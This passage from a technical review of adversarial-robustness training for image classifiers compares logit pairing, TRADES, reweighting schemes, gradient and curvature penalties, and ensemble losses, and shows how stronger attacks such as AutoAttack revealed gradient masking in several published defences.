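Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three penalties on the logits. Let z(x) be the logits for image x, x′ an adversarial example made from x, and D the L2 difference between two lists of logits. The three training losses are:

- Adversarial logit pairing: J + λ · average of D( z(x), z(x′) )
- Clean logit pairing: J_clean + λ · average of D( z(xᵢ), z(xⱼ) ) over random pairs of clean images
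- Logit squeezing: J_clean + λ · average of ‖z(x)‖

J is the loss from adversarial training, for which Kannan and colleagues used an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. J_clean is the ordinary loss on clean images, and ‖z(x)‖ is the overall size of the logits.

Adversarial training gives x and x′ the same label, but it gives the network no information that x′ is more similar to x than to other images of the same class. Adversarial pairing was meant to add that information. Clean pairing began as a control. It pairs random images, usually from different classes, so any benefit must come from the penalty and not from matching an image with its altered copy. To the researchers' surprise, it seemed to make networks highly robust on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, which discourages overconfidence, and tested this with logit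 squeezing. Both methods take little compute because neither needs adversarial examples during training.

The penalties were somewhat suspect from the start, because a network can shrink all three by dividing every logit by the same number, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The ordinary loss discourages this, since smaller logits mean lower confidence in the right answer. But neither clean pairing nor squeezing directly rewards a network for moving the boundary further from the images.

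### Longer attacks on the logit penalties

The most striking claim was that adversarial pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues measured both under targeted attacks of at most ten steps, with a budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. Pairing slowed the attack, but accuracy still fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks produced the chosen wrong class. An undefended network's accuracy was also near 0% at this budget.

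Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result, but said their 27.9% came from different models, which they hadn't released, so nobody has refuted that figure on the model that produced it. But it was measured with ten-step attacks, and even with the designers' own test code, Engstrom and colleagues found much lower accuracy on the released model when they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100.

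They also criticised Kannan and colleagues for training against targeted attacks, which may not find the most harmful change available. The min-max form of adversarial training requires training against that worst case.

The released model had learned its labels from clean images only, but Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018) tested that combination and the two penalties that need less computation. They trained most of the networks themselves and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual figure for that dataset.

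The default attack ran from one starting point, taking 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The strong attack used more and larger steps, with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strong | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
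| Adversarial pairing, labels from clean images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half-adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half-adversarial training with pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Fully adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully adversarial training with pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The two penalties that take little compute had masked the gradients. On MNIST, more and larger attack steps cut the squeezed network's accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts lowered it further. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found many separate peaks, so an attack that starts in the wrong place climbs a low peak and stops. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error.

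A tester could have noticed the problem with far less computation. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-free SPSA attack reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 13.6%, about half its accuracy under default PGD.

### What adversarial pairing still adds

Adversarial pairing did not collapse in the same way. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy without any of the usual adversarial training, compared with 7.3% for half-adversarial training. The difference is 34 images out of 1,000, which is more than the choice of test images would usually produce by chance, though the comparison rests on one trained network per method. On MNIST the gain was 0.7 points according to the paper's table, but 1.7 according to its text.

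I would expect a real benefit from the penalty to appear whatever it is added to, and here it doesn't.

With fully adversarial training, pairing lowered the CIFAR-10 result from 6.7% to 6.4% and the MNIST result by 2.3 points. Results were similar on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. With half-adversarial training, pairing raised accuracy there under the strong attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. With fully adversarial training, it raised that accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

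Pairing is plausibly another way of training on adversarial examples. Even when the classification loss used clean images, the penalty still trained the network on x′, which PGD had generated. If every training image is already adversarial, the penalty would add little.

Part of the remaining gain may also not be real. Pairing can distort the loss around an image, so the same attack may miss more errors on a paired network than on an unpaired one. Mosbach and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the gain was real. AutoAttack, which might have helped them find out, came out two years later.

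### TRADES

TRADES has almost the same structure as adversarial pairing with labels from clean images, and it has fared much better. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the errors a network makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

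Reducing one part can increase the other. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

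TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

min over θ of E[ CE( p(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss and p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ over i of pᵢ · log( pᵢ / qᵢ )

For example, suppose a network with two classes gives a clean image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If an attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23, even though the predicted class stays the same. If the attack changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.55. With β = 6, the penalty is 1.4 in the first case and 3.3 in the second, while the cross-entropy on the clean image is only 0.1.

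Each round of training has an inner and an outer step. In the inner step, PGD searches for the permitted change that raises the divergence most. It starts from a copy of the clean image with a tiny amount of random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten PGD steps of size 0.007 and limited the change to 0.031. In the outer step, they held the altered images fixed and updated the weights to reduce the whole loss.

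The inner step doesn't use the correct label, unlike the attack in adversarial pairing, which raises the ordinary classification loss. The penalty therefore works on unlabelled images.

β sets how much a stable output counts compared with a correct one. On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 lifted accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. If β were large enough, the best strategy would be to give every image the same answer.

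Zhang and colleagues reported 56.4% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD for their larger CIFAR-10 network with β = 6. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, AutoAttack lowered this to 53.1%, and it lowered the MNIST figure from 95.6% to 92.8%. Both drops are modest, about as large as the one for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The best single attack that Yu and colleagues tried on Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network left 53.3%, which is close to the AutoAttack result even though the two search methods are quite different.

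TRADES scored nine points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, but the penalty accounts for only a small part of that gap. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained both methods on the same architecture with modern settings. With weight averaging, which smooths a network's weights over the later part of training, adversarial training reached 54.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and TRADES reached 54.3%. Without it, the figures were 51.4% and 53.2%. On this evidence, the penalty adds between 0.3 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-10.

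The penalty's effect also depends on the inner attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a single-step inner attack to save time. Single-step training can suddenly leave a network with no robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Neither TRADES nor adversarial pairing prevented it.

### Unstable training runs

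The similarity to logit pairing raises a worry about masked gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues investigated this in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* by training the same small network many times on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, changing only the random seed.

With β = 3, one run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. A second run had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Most of that drop came from Square Attack, which reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%. Choosing the run with the higher PGD accuracy would therefore have selected the network that was about half as robust to AutoAttack.

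Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1. The batch size is the number of images used for each weight update.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

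Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability at β = 3, even with the smallest batches, but not at β = 1. Reducing the rate during training, as most researchers do, didn't remove the instability at β = 1 either. Networks trained that way averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 result, at β = 6, is therefore fairly safe. *SORA* (2026) uses the same value for its comparisons there. Results at low β on datasets with many classes are more doubtful, particularly if PGD was the only attack.

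**The proposed cause.** The inner step pushes the outputs on clean and altered images apart, and the outer step pulls them back together. Neither step compares the output on the altered image with the correct label. Li and colleagues think that the network can therefore learn to defeat this attack by making gradient steps change its output very little, even though harmful changes to the image still exist.

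Their evidence comes from tracking an unstable run. When the stationarity measure rose sharply, meaning that PGD was no longer converging, accuracy on altered training images reached and briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones. In the same epoch (one pass through the training data), the weight gradient of the divergence term spiked in several batches, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

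This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, and the effect of β seems to count against it. The runs with the largest β were the most stable, though one might expect them to be the least stable if the divergence term causes the trouble. Perhaps a small β allows training to reduce the cross-entropy term by fitting the clean images closely, and masking then becomes the easiest way to keep the penalty low. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

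Some unstable runs recovered without help. In one of them, the stationarity measure fell almost to zero at epoch 142, just as accuracy on clean training images dipped. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused an unusually large weight update, which moved the network out of the region where its gradients misled the attack.

Their remedy produces such a jolt on purpose:

1. After each epoch, measure how far PGD is from finishing its search on the validation images.
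2. If the value exceeds a threshold, don't save that version of the network as the best so far.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, then return to normal training.

With the remedy, average accuracy under AutoAttack across a set of unstable seeds rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, matching the 20.1% of normal runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, as expected if the higher figure overstated robustness. The remedy adds little computation because the validation attack already computes the gradients. It would fail to detect a network whose gradients vanish completely, because the stationarity measure would also be zero.

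### Weighting the training images

Adversarial training and TRADES weight every training image equally, though some lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Several methods give these vulnerable images more weight, and the results depend heavily on how they set the weights.

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) puts the weight on the classification loss. It minimises the average of

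wᵢ · CE( p(xᵢ′), yᵢ ), with wᵢ = ( 1 + tanh( 5 · (1 − 2κᵢ/T) ) ) / 2

Here κᵢ is the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network on image i, up to a maximum of T. With T = 10, an image has a weight of 0.98 if the network is fooled after three steps and 0.02 if it is fooled after seven. If the network still classifies the image correctly after all ten steps, the weight is about 0.00005, so the network learns almost nothing from that image.

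In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 before the softmax while running PGD. This lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from the reported 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change made PGD weaker against ordinary adversarial training, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. Using 200 small PGD steps without the scaling had barely affected GAIRAT, so a tester who only ran the attack for longer would have missed the fault.

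GAIRAT's logits are probably too close together, so the cross-entropy gradient pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once. Multiplying the logits concentrates the attack on the nearest wrong class. When a network is so confident that the gradient vanishes, dividing the logits restores the gradient.

ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization), the method that Yang and colleagues proposed, puts the weight on the penalty instead:

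CE( p(x), y ) + 2λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x′) )

where p_y(x′) is the probability that the network still gives the correct class under attack. An image that keeps a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one that drops to 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. The first term also uses label smoothing, and every clean image counts equally in it.

An earlier method, MART, also weights a divergence penalty, but by the network's doubt about the clean image. Yang and colleagues compared all of these on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture and 20 steps of PGD:

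| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 3.5 |
| TRADES | 85.9% | 56.8% | 54.3% | 2.5 |
| GAIRAT | 85.4% | 67.3% | 46.4% | 20.9 |
| MART | 83.2% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 6.0 |
| ARoW | 87.7% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 3.2 |

GAIRAT ranked first under PGD but last under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 55.2%, twelve points below the PGD figure. ARoW's accuracy fell about as much as that of ordinary adversarial training. Yang and colleagues saved the version of each network that did best under PGD on the test images, which may have favoured versions with masked gradients and made GAIRAT look worse than it otherwise would have.

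ARoW beat TRADES by 0.8 points under AutoAttack. Label smoothing explains little of this gain, since ARoW without smoothing still beat TRADES with smoothing by 0.4 points. Weight averaging matters more. Without it, the gain disappeared (53.0% robust accuracy for ARoW and 53.2% for TRADES), though ARoW was still two points more accurate on clean images.

These experiments don't show that weights work better on the penalty than on the classification loss. MART weights its penalty and still lost six points. GAIRAT's weights are also far more extreme than ARoW's, and none of the experiments changed the position of the weights while keeping their size fixed.

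AI-designed methods have since used this kind of weighting. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, one system designed a TRADES variant that multiplies both the divergence and an added adversarial cross-entropy term by 1 − p_y(x′). This variant ranked last on MNIST and first on both CIFAR datasets among the designs from five AI models.

### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

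Researchers are still refining these penalties, and the gains under AutoAttack are small. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares TRADES with ADV-COMP-SUM, a training method based on a theory of how well a loss tracks the actual error rate. On CIFAR-10, ADV-COMP-SUM reached 55.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and TRADES reached 55.2%, averaged over three runs. The lead was larger under 40 steps of PGD, at 1.4 points. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, ADV-COMP-SUM reached 31.1% under AutoAttack, 1.1 points more than TRADES.

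*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) moves the divergence into the training attack. The attack increases the sum of the cross-entropy on the altered image and the divergence from the clean output, so it disturbs all the class probabilities, not only that of the correct class.

Other methods replace the clean output as the target, since it is a poor one when the network is unsure of the clean image or gets it wrong. One alternative uses an inverse adversarial example, an image altered within the budget to lower the loss, which makes the network more confident in the correct class. Training then pulls the output on the adversarial example towards the output on the inverse example.

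Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that some of the added confidence comes from the background and not the object. Their earlier method, DHAT (2025), runs the network on the background alone and subtracts the resulting logits from the target. But backgrounds can also help, as snow does in recognising a snowplough. Their new method, HICAT, therefore subtracts only a fraction, w:

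target logits = z(x̌) − w · z

where x̌ is the inverse adversarial example. A small network, trained beforehand and then frozen, chooses w between 0 and 1 for each image. The penalty is the divergence between the probabilities from these target logits and those on the adversarial example. A second penalty encourages the network to separate object from background.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on a common architecture, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. UIAT is an earlier method that uses inverse adversarial examples without correcting for the background.

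| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 50.7% | 27.3% | 38.9% |
| UIAT | 52.2% | 29.0% | 40.2% |
| DHAT | 53.1% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| HICAT | 54.6% | 31.2% | 42.9% |

Choosing w for each image seems to matter. With fixed weights, HICAT kept 53.0% on CIFAR-10, no better than DHAT, and with one weight per class it kept 53.7%.

PGD overestimates the robustness of these methods more than it does for TRADES. On CIFAR-10, HICAT scored 61.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 6.9 points less under AutoAttack. The difference for DHAT was about the same, while for TRADES in Yang and colleagues' experiments it was 2.5 points. The architectures and training settings differ, but training a model to match a very confident target could plausibly make the cross-entropy gradient less useful to an attacker. The AutoAttack figures are therefore the ones to compare.

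Extra training images helped more than changing the penalty. Luo and colleagues also trained a larger HICAT network on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images added. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.8% with 5,000 synthetic images and 62.2% with 200,000.

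## Experiments on penalties for smoothness, feature geometry and ensemble diversity

TRADES and adversarial logit pairing compare a network's outputs on a clean image and an altered one, so they must first generate the altered image. Another approach needs less computation because it uses only the clean image. If the loss hardly changes when the pixel values change a little, small alterations should do little harm. Researchers have therefore penalised the slope and curvature of the loss around each image. Others have redesigned the loss to spread a network's features apart, or to make several networks disagree about the wrong answers.

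### Penalising the slope

Close to an image x, a smooth loss is approximately a straight line in the change δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨δ, ∇ₓL(x)⟩

Under the max-norm, the most an attacker can add is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, just as in a linear model. The min-max problem of adversarial training then becomes

min over θ of E[ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁ ]

For small ε, penalising the 1-norm of the gradient therefore amounts to adversarial training, but without having to compute an attack. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that, to first order, Goodfellow and colleagues' method of training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples amounts to the same penalty with weight ε/2.

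They also corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate that the damage grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Networks usually start training with weights whose size is proportional to 1/√n, so the damage grows only in proportion to √n. Doubling the width and height of the images therefore doubles the damage.

A network can also lower the penalty by becoming more confident, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient without moving the decision boundary. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured gradients on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. On an undefended network, ten steps of PGD failed on only about 25 of them. The 1-norm of the gradient averaged 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack fooled the network on all 10,000, so even the images with small gradients were not robust.

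### Curvature

The straight-line estimate also leaves out the next term of the expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each pixel value changes. If ν is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, this term is at most ½ν‖δ‖₂². For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget ε of 8/255, this bound is about 1.5ν. The error is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the budget, so halving ε cuts the error to a quarter, while the slope term falls by half.

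Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out what curvature does to the distance between an image and the nearest error. If the loss is quadratic and the gradient points in the most curved direction, the L2 distance is

r = ( ‖g‖ / ν ) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

where g is the gradient at the image and c is how far the loss must rise before the answer changes. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 for a flat loss, 0.5 for a curvature of 4 and 0.25 for a curvature of 24.

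As the gradient shrinks to zero, the distance tends to √(2c/ν). An image with zero gradient can therefore still have an error nearby, at a distance of 0.1 if c = 1 and ν = 200. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that penalising the gradient alone can give a false sense of robustness for this reason.

Their own penalty, CURE, targets the curvature. The full Hessian has over nine million entries for each CIFAR-10 image, so they measure how much the gradient changes over a short step h in a direction z:

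R = ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² / h²

CURE penalises curvature in directions where the loss is likely to curve most. On a large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it kept 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 38.5% for CURE and 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of CURE's robustness is therefore real, but its designers were generous in calling it "on par with adversarial training".

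Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise the slope and curvature of the margin between two logits instead of those of the loss. They proved that with two classes, any change that alters the answer must have at least the size

max over R of min{ R, m / ( ‖∇m‖ + ½RK ) }

where m is the margin at the image and K is the largest curvature within a distance R. For a margin of 2 and a slope of 4, the bound is 0.5 if the function is flat and about 0.37 if K is 8. Multiplying the logits gains nothing here, because m, its slope and K all grow together. Finding K over a whole neighbourhood costs too much during training, so they penalise the curvature at the image itself. In preliminary tests on MNIST and a set of clothing images, this beat a penalty on the slope alone at the larger budgets.

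### Local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the straight-line error directly. Their measure is the largest error anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − ⟨δ, ∇ₓL(x)⟩ |

No permitted change can move the loss by more than |⟨δ, ∇ₓL⟩| + γ, since the first part is what the slope predicts and γ is the most by which that prediction can be wrong. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) makes both parts small. For each image, a short PGD search looks for the change δ* at which the straight line fits worst, and training then minimises

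L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|⟨δ*, ∇ₓL(x)⟩|

LLR loses the computational savings of using clean images alone, but its search can be much shorter than in adversarial training. When Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10 and a strong attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under attack was about 46%. LLR reached 44.5% with only two steps, even without its slope term.

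The table compares four methods trained with the same CIFAR-10 architecture. The last column gives results under the strongest attack used, which targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

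Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker attack and third under the stronger one. LLR's accuracy was about two points lower under the stronger attack, at 52.8%, and AutoAttack later gave the same figure. Of the 49 networks Croce and Hein tested, LLR's was the only one whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower.

On ImageNet, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36 on the same hardware. Qin and colleagues measured this on 1,000 images and skipped the attack that targets each wrong class in turn, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, that attack reduced the accuracy of adversarial training more than that of LLR, so it probably wouldn't have reversed the ImageNet result. At 16/255, LLR no longer had an advantage. It kept 6.1% accuracy, compared with 6.3% for adversarial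 training, and was 13 points worse on clean images. Qin and colleagues doubt that this budget is a fair test, since many of the altered photographs contained visible pieces of other objects.

### A gradient penalty that works on ImageNet

Until recently, the plain gradient penalty had a poor reputation on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revived it for a Swin transformer, a modern image network. They trained only on clean images, and their loss was a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and the 1-norm of its gradient. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three budgets.

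| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4/255, the penalty gives more than 90% of the robustness of adversarial training and takes 63% of the computing time. Its deficit grows from 0.4 points to 1.2 and then 4.5 as the budget doubles twice, which is roughly what an error proportional to ε² would produce. But the comparison slightly favours the penalty at the small budgets, because the adversarial training was for 4/255 throughout.

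Earlier attempts to train with a gradient penalty failed because most networks used the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Training with this penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so the calculation doesn't capture how the penalty would change if a neuron switched on or off.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of smooth activations by replacing ReLU with GELU in an older network, ResNet-50. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network reached 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 16.9% on clean images, while the GELU network reached 30.0% and 60.3%. The same swap raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training by just one percentage point, from 31.6% to 32.6%.

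Penalising the cross-entropy gradient might well mask gradients rather than make a network more robust, but the Swin network passed the checks that its designers ran. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks fooled it on only 0.02% more of the images, and adding two further attacks, one with a different loss, fooled it on 0.08% more. Its accuracy was 63.6% on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under direct PGD. Since AutoAttack relies mainly on losses other than cross-entropy, overconfidence alone is very unlikely to explain the network's 51.6% accuracy under that attack.

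The remaining deficit seems to come from the area around each image. The two robust networks had almost the same slope and curvature at the clean images, but slope and curvature rose faster in the direction of an attack in the network trained with the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that that network overfits to the clean images.

The penalty was nevertheless more stable than one-step adversarial training, which is equivalent to it for small ε. One-step training collapsed after 43 epochs, and by epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack but 10% under 100 steps of PGD. One-step training measures the loss only at the end of a single large step, so a network can do well by curving the loss surface downwards there. That curvature doesn't reduce the penalty, which measures the slope at the image itself.

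On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.6% with the gradient penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training. The adversarial training baseline was weak, with only 69.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that controls the gradient's direction but not its size. The penalty is lower when the gradient of a class's logit is concentrated on the edges in the photograph, as it is in robust networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 35.0%. An earlier version, which used the absolute value of the gradient, produced no robustness because the network learned to flip the gradient's sign rapidly from pixel to pixel.

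### How sharply the activation bends

If smooth activations help, one might expect the smoothest to be best. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found otherwise for adversarially trained networks. They used families of activations with a setting α that controls how sharply the function bends at zero. Two of them are

softplus: ln(1 + e^(αx)) / α
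Swish: x / (1 + e^(−αx))

The largest second derivative is α/4 for softplus and α/2 for Swish, and both functions approach ReLU as α grows. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two architectures, three training methods including TRADES, and both CIFAR datasets. The usual versions, with α = 1, have much smaller maximum second derivatives of 0.25 for softplus and 0.5 for Swish. Qin and colleagues used softplus with α = 1 for LLR.

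Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little, but the same peak in so many experiments is unlikely to be chance. Their explanation for the low end, that a gentle activation limits what the network can express, is less convincing, because a plain layered network can undo any change in α by scaling the weights before each activation and scaling those after it the opposite way. The setting more likely affects how training proceeds. Their explanation for the high end does concern training, since it is about how the loss curves as the weights change, not as the image changes. The result is useful for choosing an activation, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that a flatter loss around each image helps.

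### The ensemble-diversity penalty

Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, which limits what a defender gains by averaging several networks. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke tried to prevent this by training the networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Its loss is

Σ over m of CE( f_m(x), y ) − α·entropy( f(x) ) − β·Vol²

Here f_m(x) is the list of probabilities from network m, and f(x) combines all the lists. The entropy term discourages overconfidence. To compute the volume, one removes the correct class's probability from each list and rescales the rest to unit length. *Two is Better than One* (2025) writes the squared volume as a determinant and puts its logarithm in the loss. For two networks, the squared volume is one minus the square of the inner product of the rescaled lists.

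Suppose the correct class is "cat". One network gives "dog" a probability of 0.08 and "ship" 0.02, while the other gives "dog" 0.02 and "ship" 0.08. The squared volume is then 0.78. It would be zero if the two networks agreed on the probability of each class. Because of the rescaling, it would still be 0.78 if all four probabilities were a thousand times smaller. Training can therefore increase the reward by rearranging tiny probabilities, which need not move the decision boundary.

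The ensemble's designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the loss that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work if run properly. Two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network (30.4% accuracy against 27.8%). An attack starting from the original image also tended to beat PGD, which differs only in starting from a random point.

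The designers' attacks had taken ten steps of ε/10. That is just enough to carry a pixel value from its original position to the edge of the budget, if every step goes the same way. From a random start on the wrong side it isn't enough, which probably explains the second oddity. Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published, 10 steps | 48% |
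| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the images that remain | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so they switched to the boundary attack. It starts from an image well outside the budget that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original. They generated the starting images using PGD with a budget of 0.15.

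Changing the step size alone removed almost half of the reported accuracy. None of the attacks used the diversity penalty. An attacker with the weights can treat the ensemble as a single network, whether or not its members disagree.

### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The thirteen defences also included the network whose top logit was near 0 and whose others were near −200. Its designers had replaced the cross-entropy loss in training with one that pulls the features g(x) towards a fixed point for the correct class, called its centre. The logit for class i is the negative distance to that class's centre, μᵢ:

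zᵢ(x) = −‖g(x) − μᵢ‖₂

This explains the odd logits. On a clean image that the network has learned well, the features lie very close to the correct centre and about 200 away from each of the others.

The wrong centres are also all about equally far away, which probably explains why dividing the logits lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. After the division, as with GAIRAT, the gradient pulls the image towards all the wrong classes at once. The attack that worked minimised

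‖g(x′) − μᵢ‖₂²

for one wrong class i at a time. The squared distance has a strong slope even when the features are far from the target, and the search has only one destination. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

The loss also added no measurable robustness to adversarial training. Its designers reported 55.0% accuracy under attack for the combination, but AutoAttack reduced this to 43.5%, about the same as for Mądry and colleagues' network. The cross-entropy attack alone had left accuracy at 57.1%.

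### Harder to fool or harder to search

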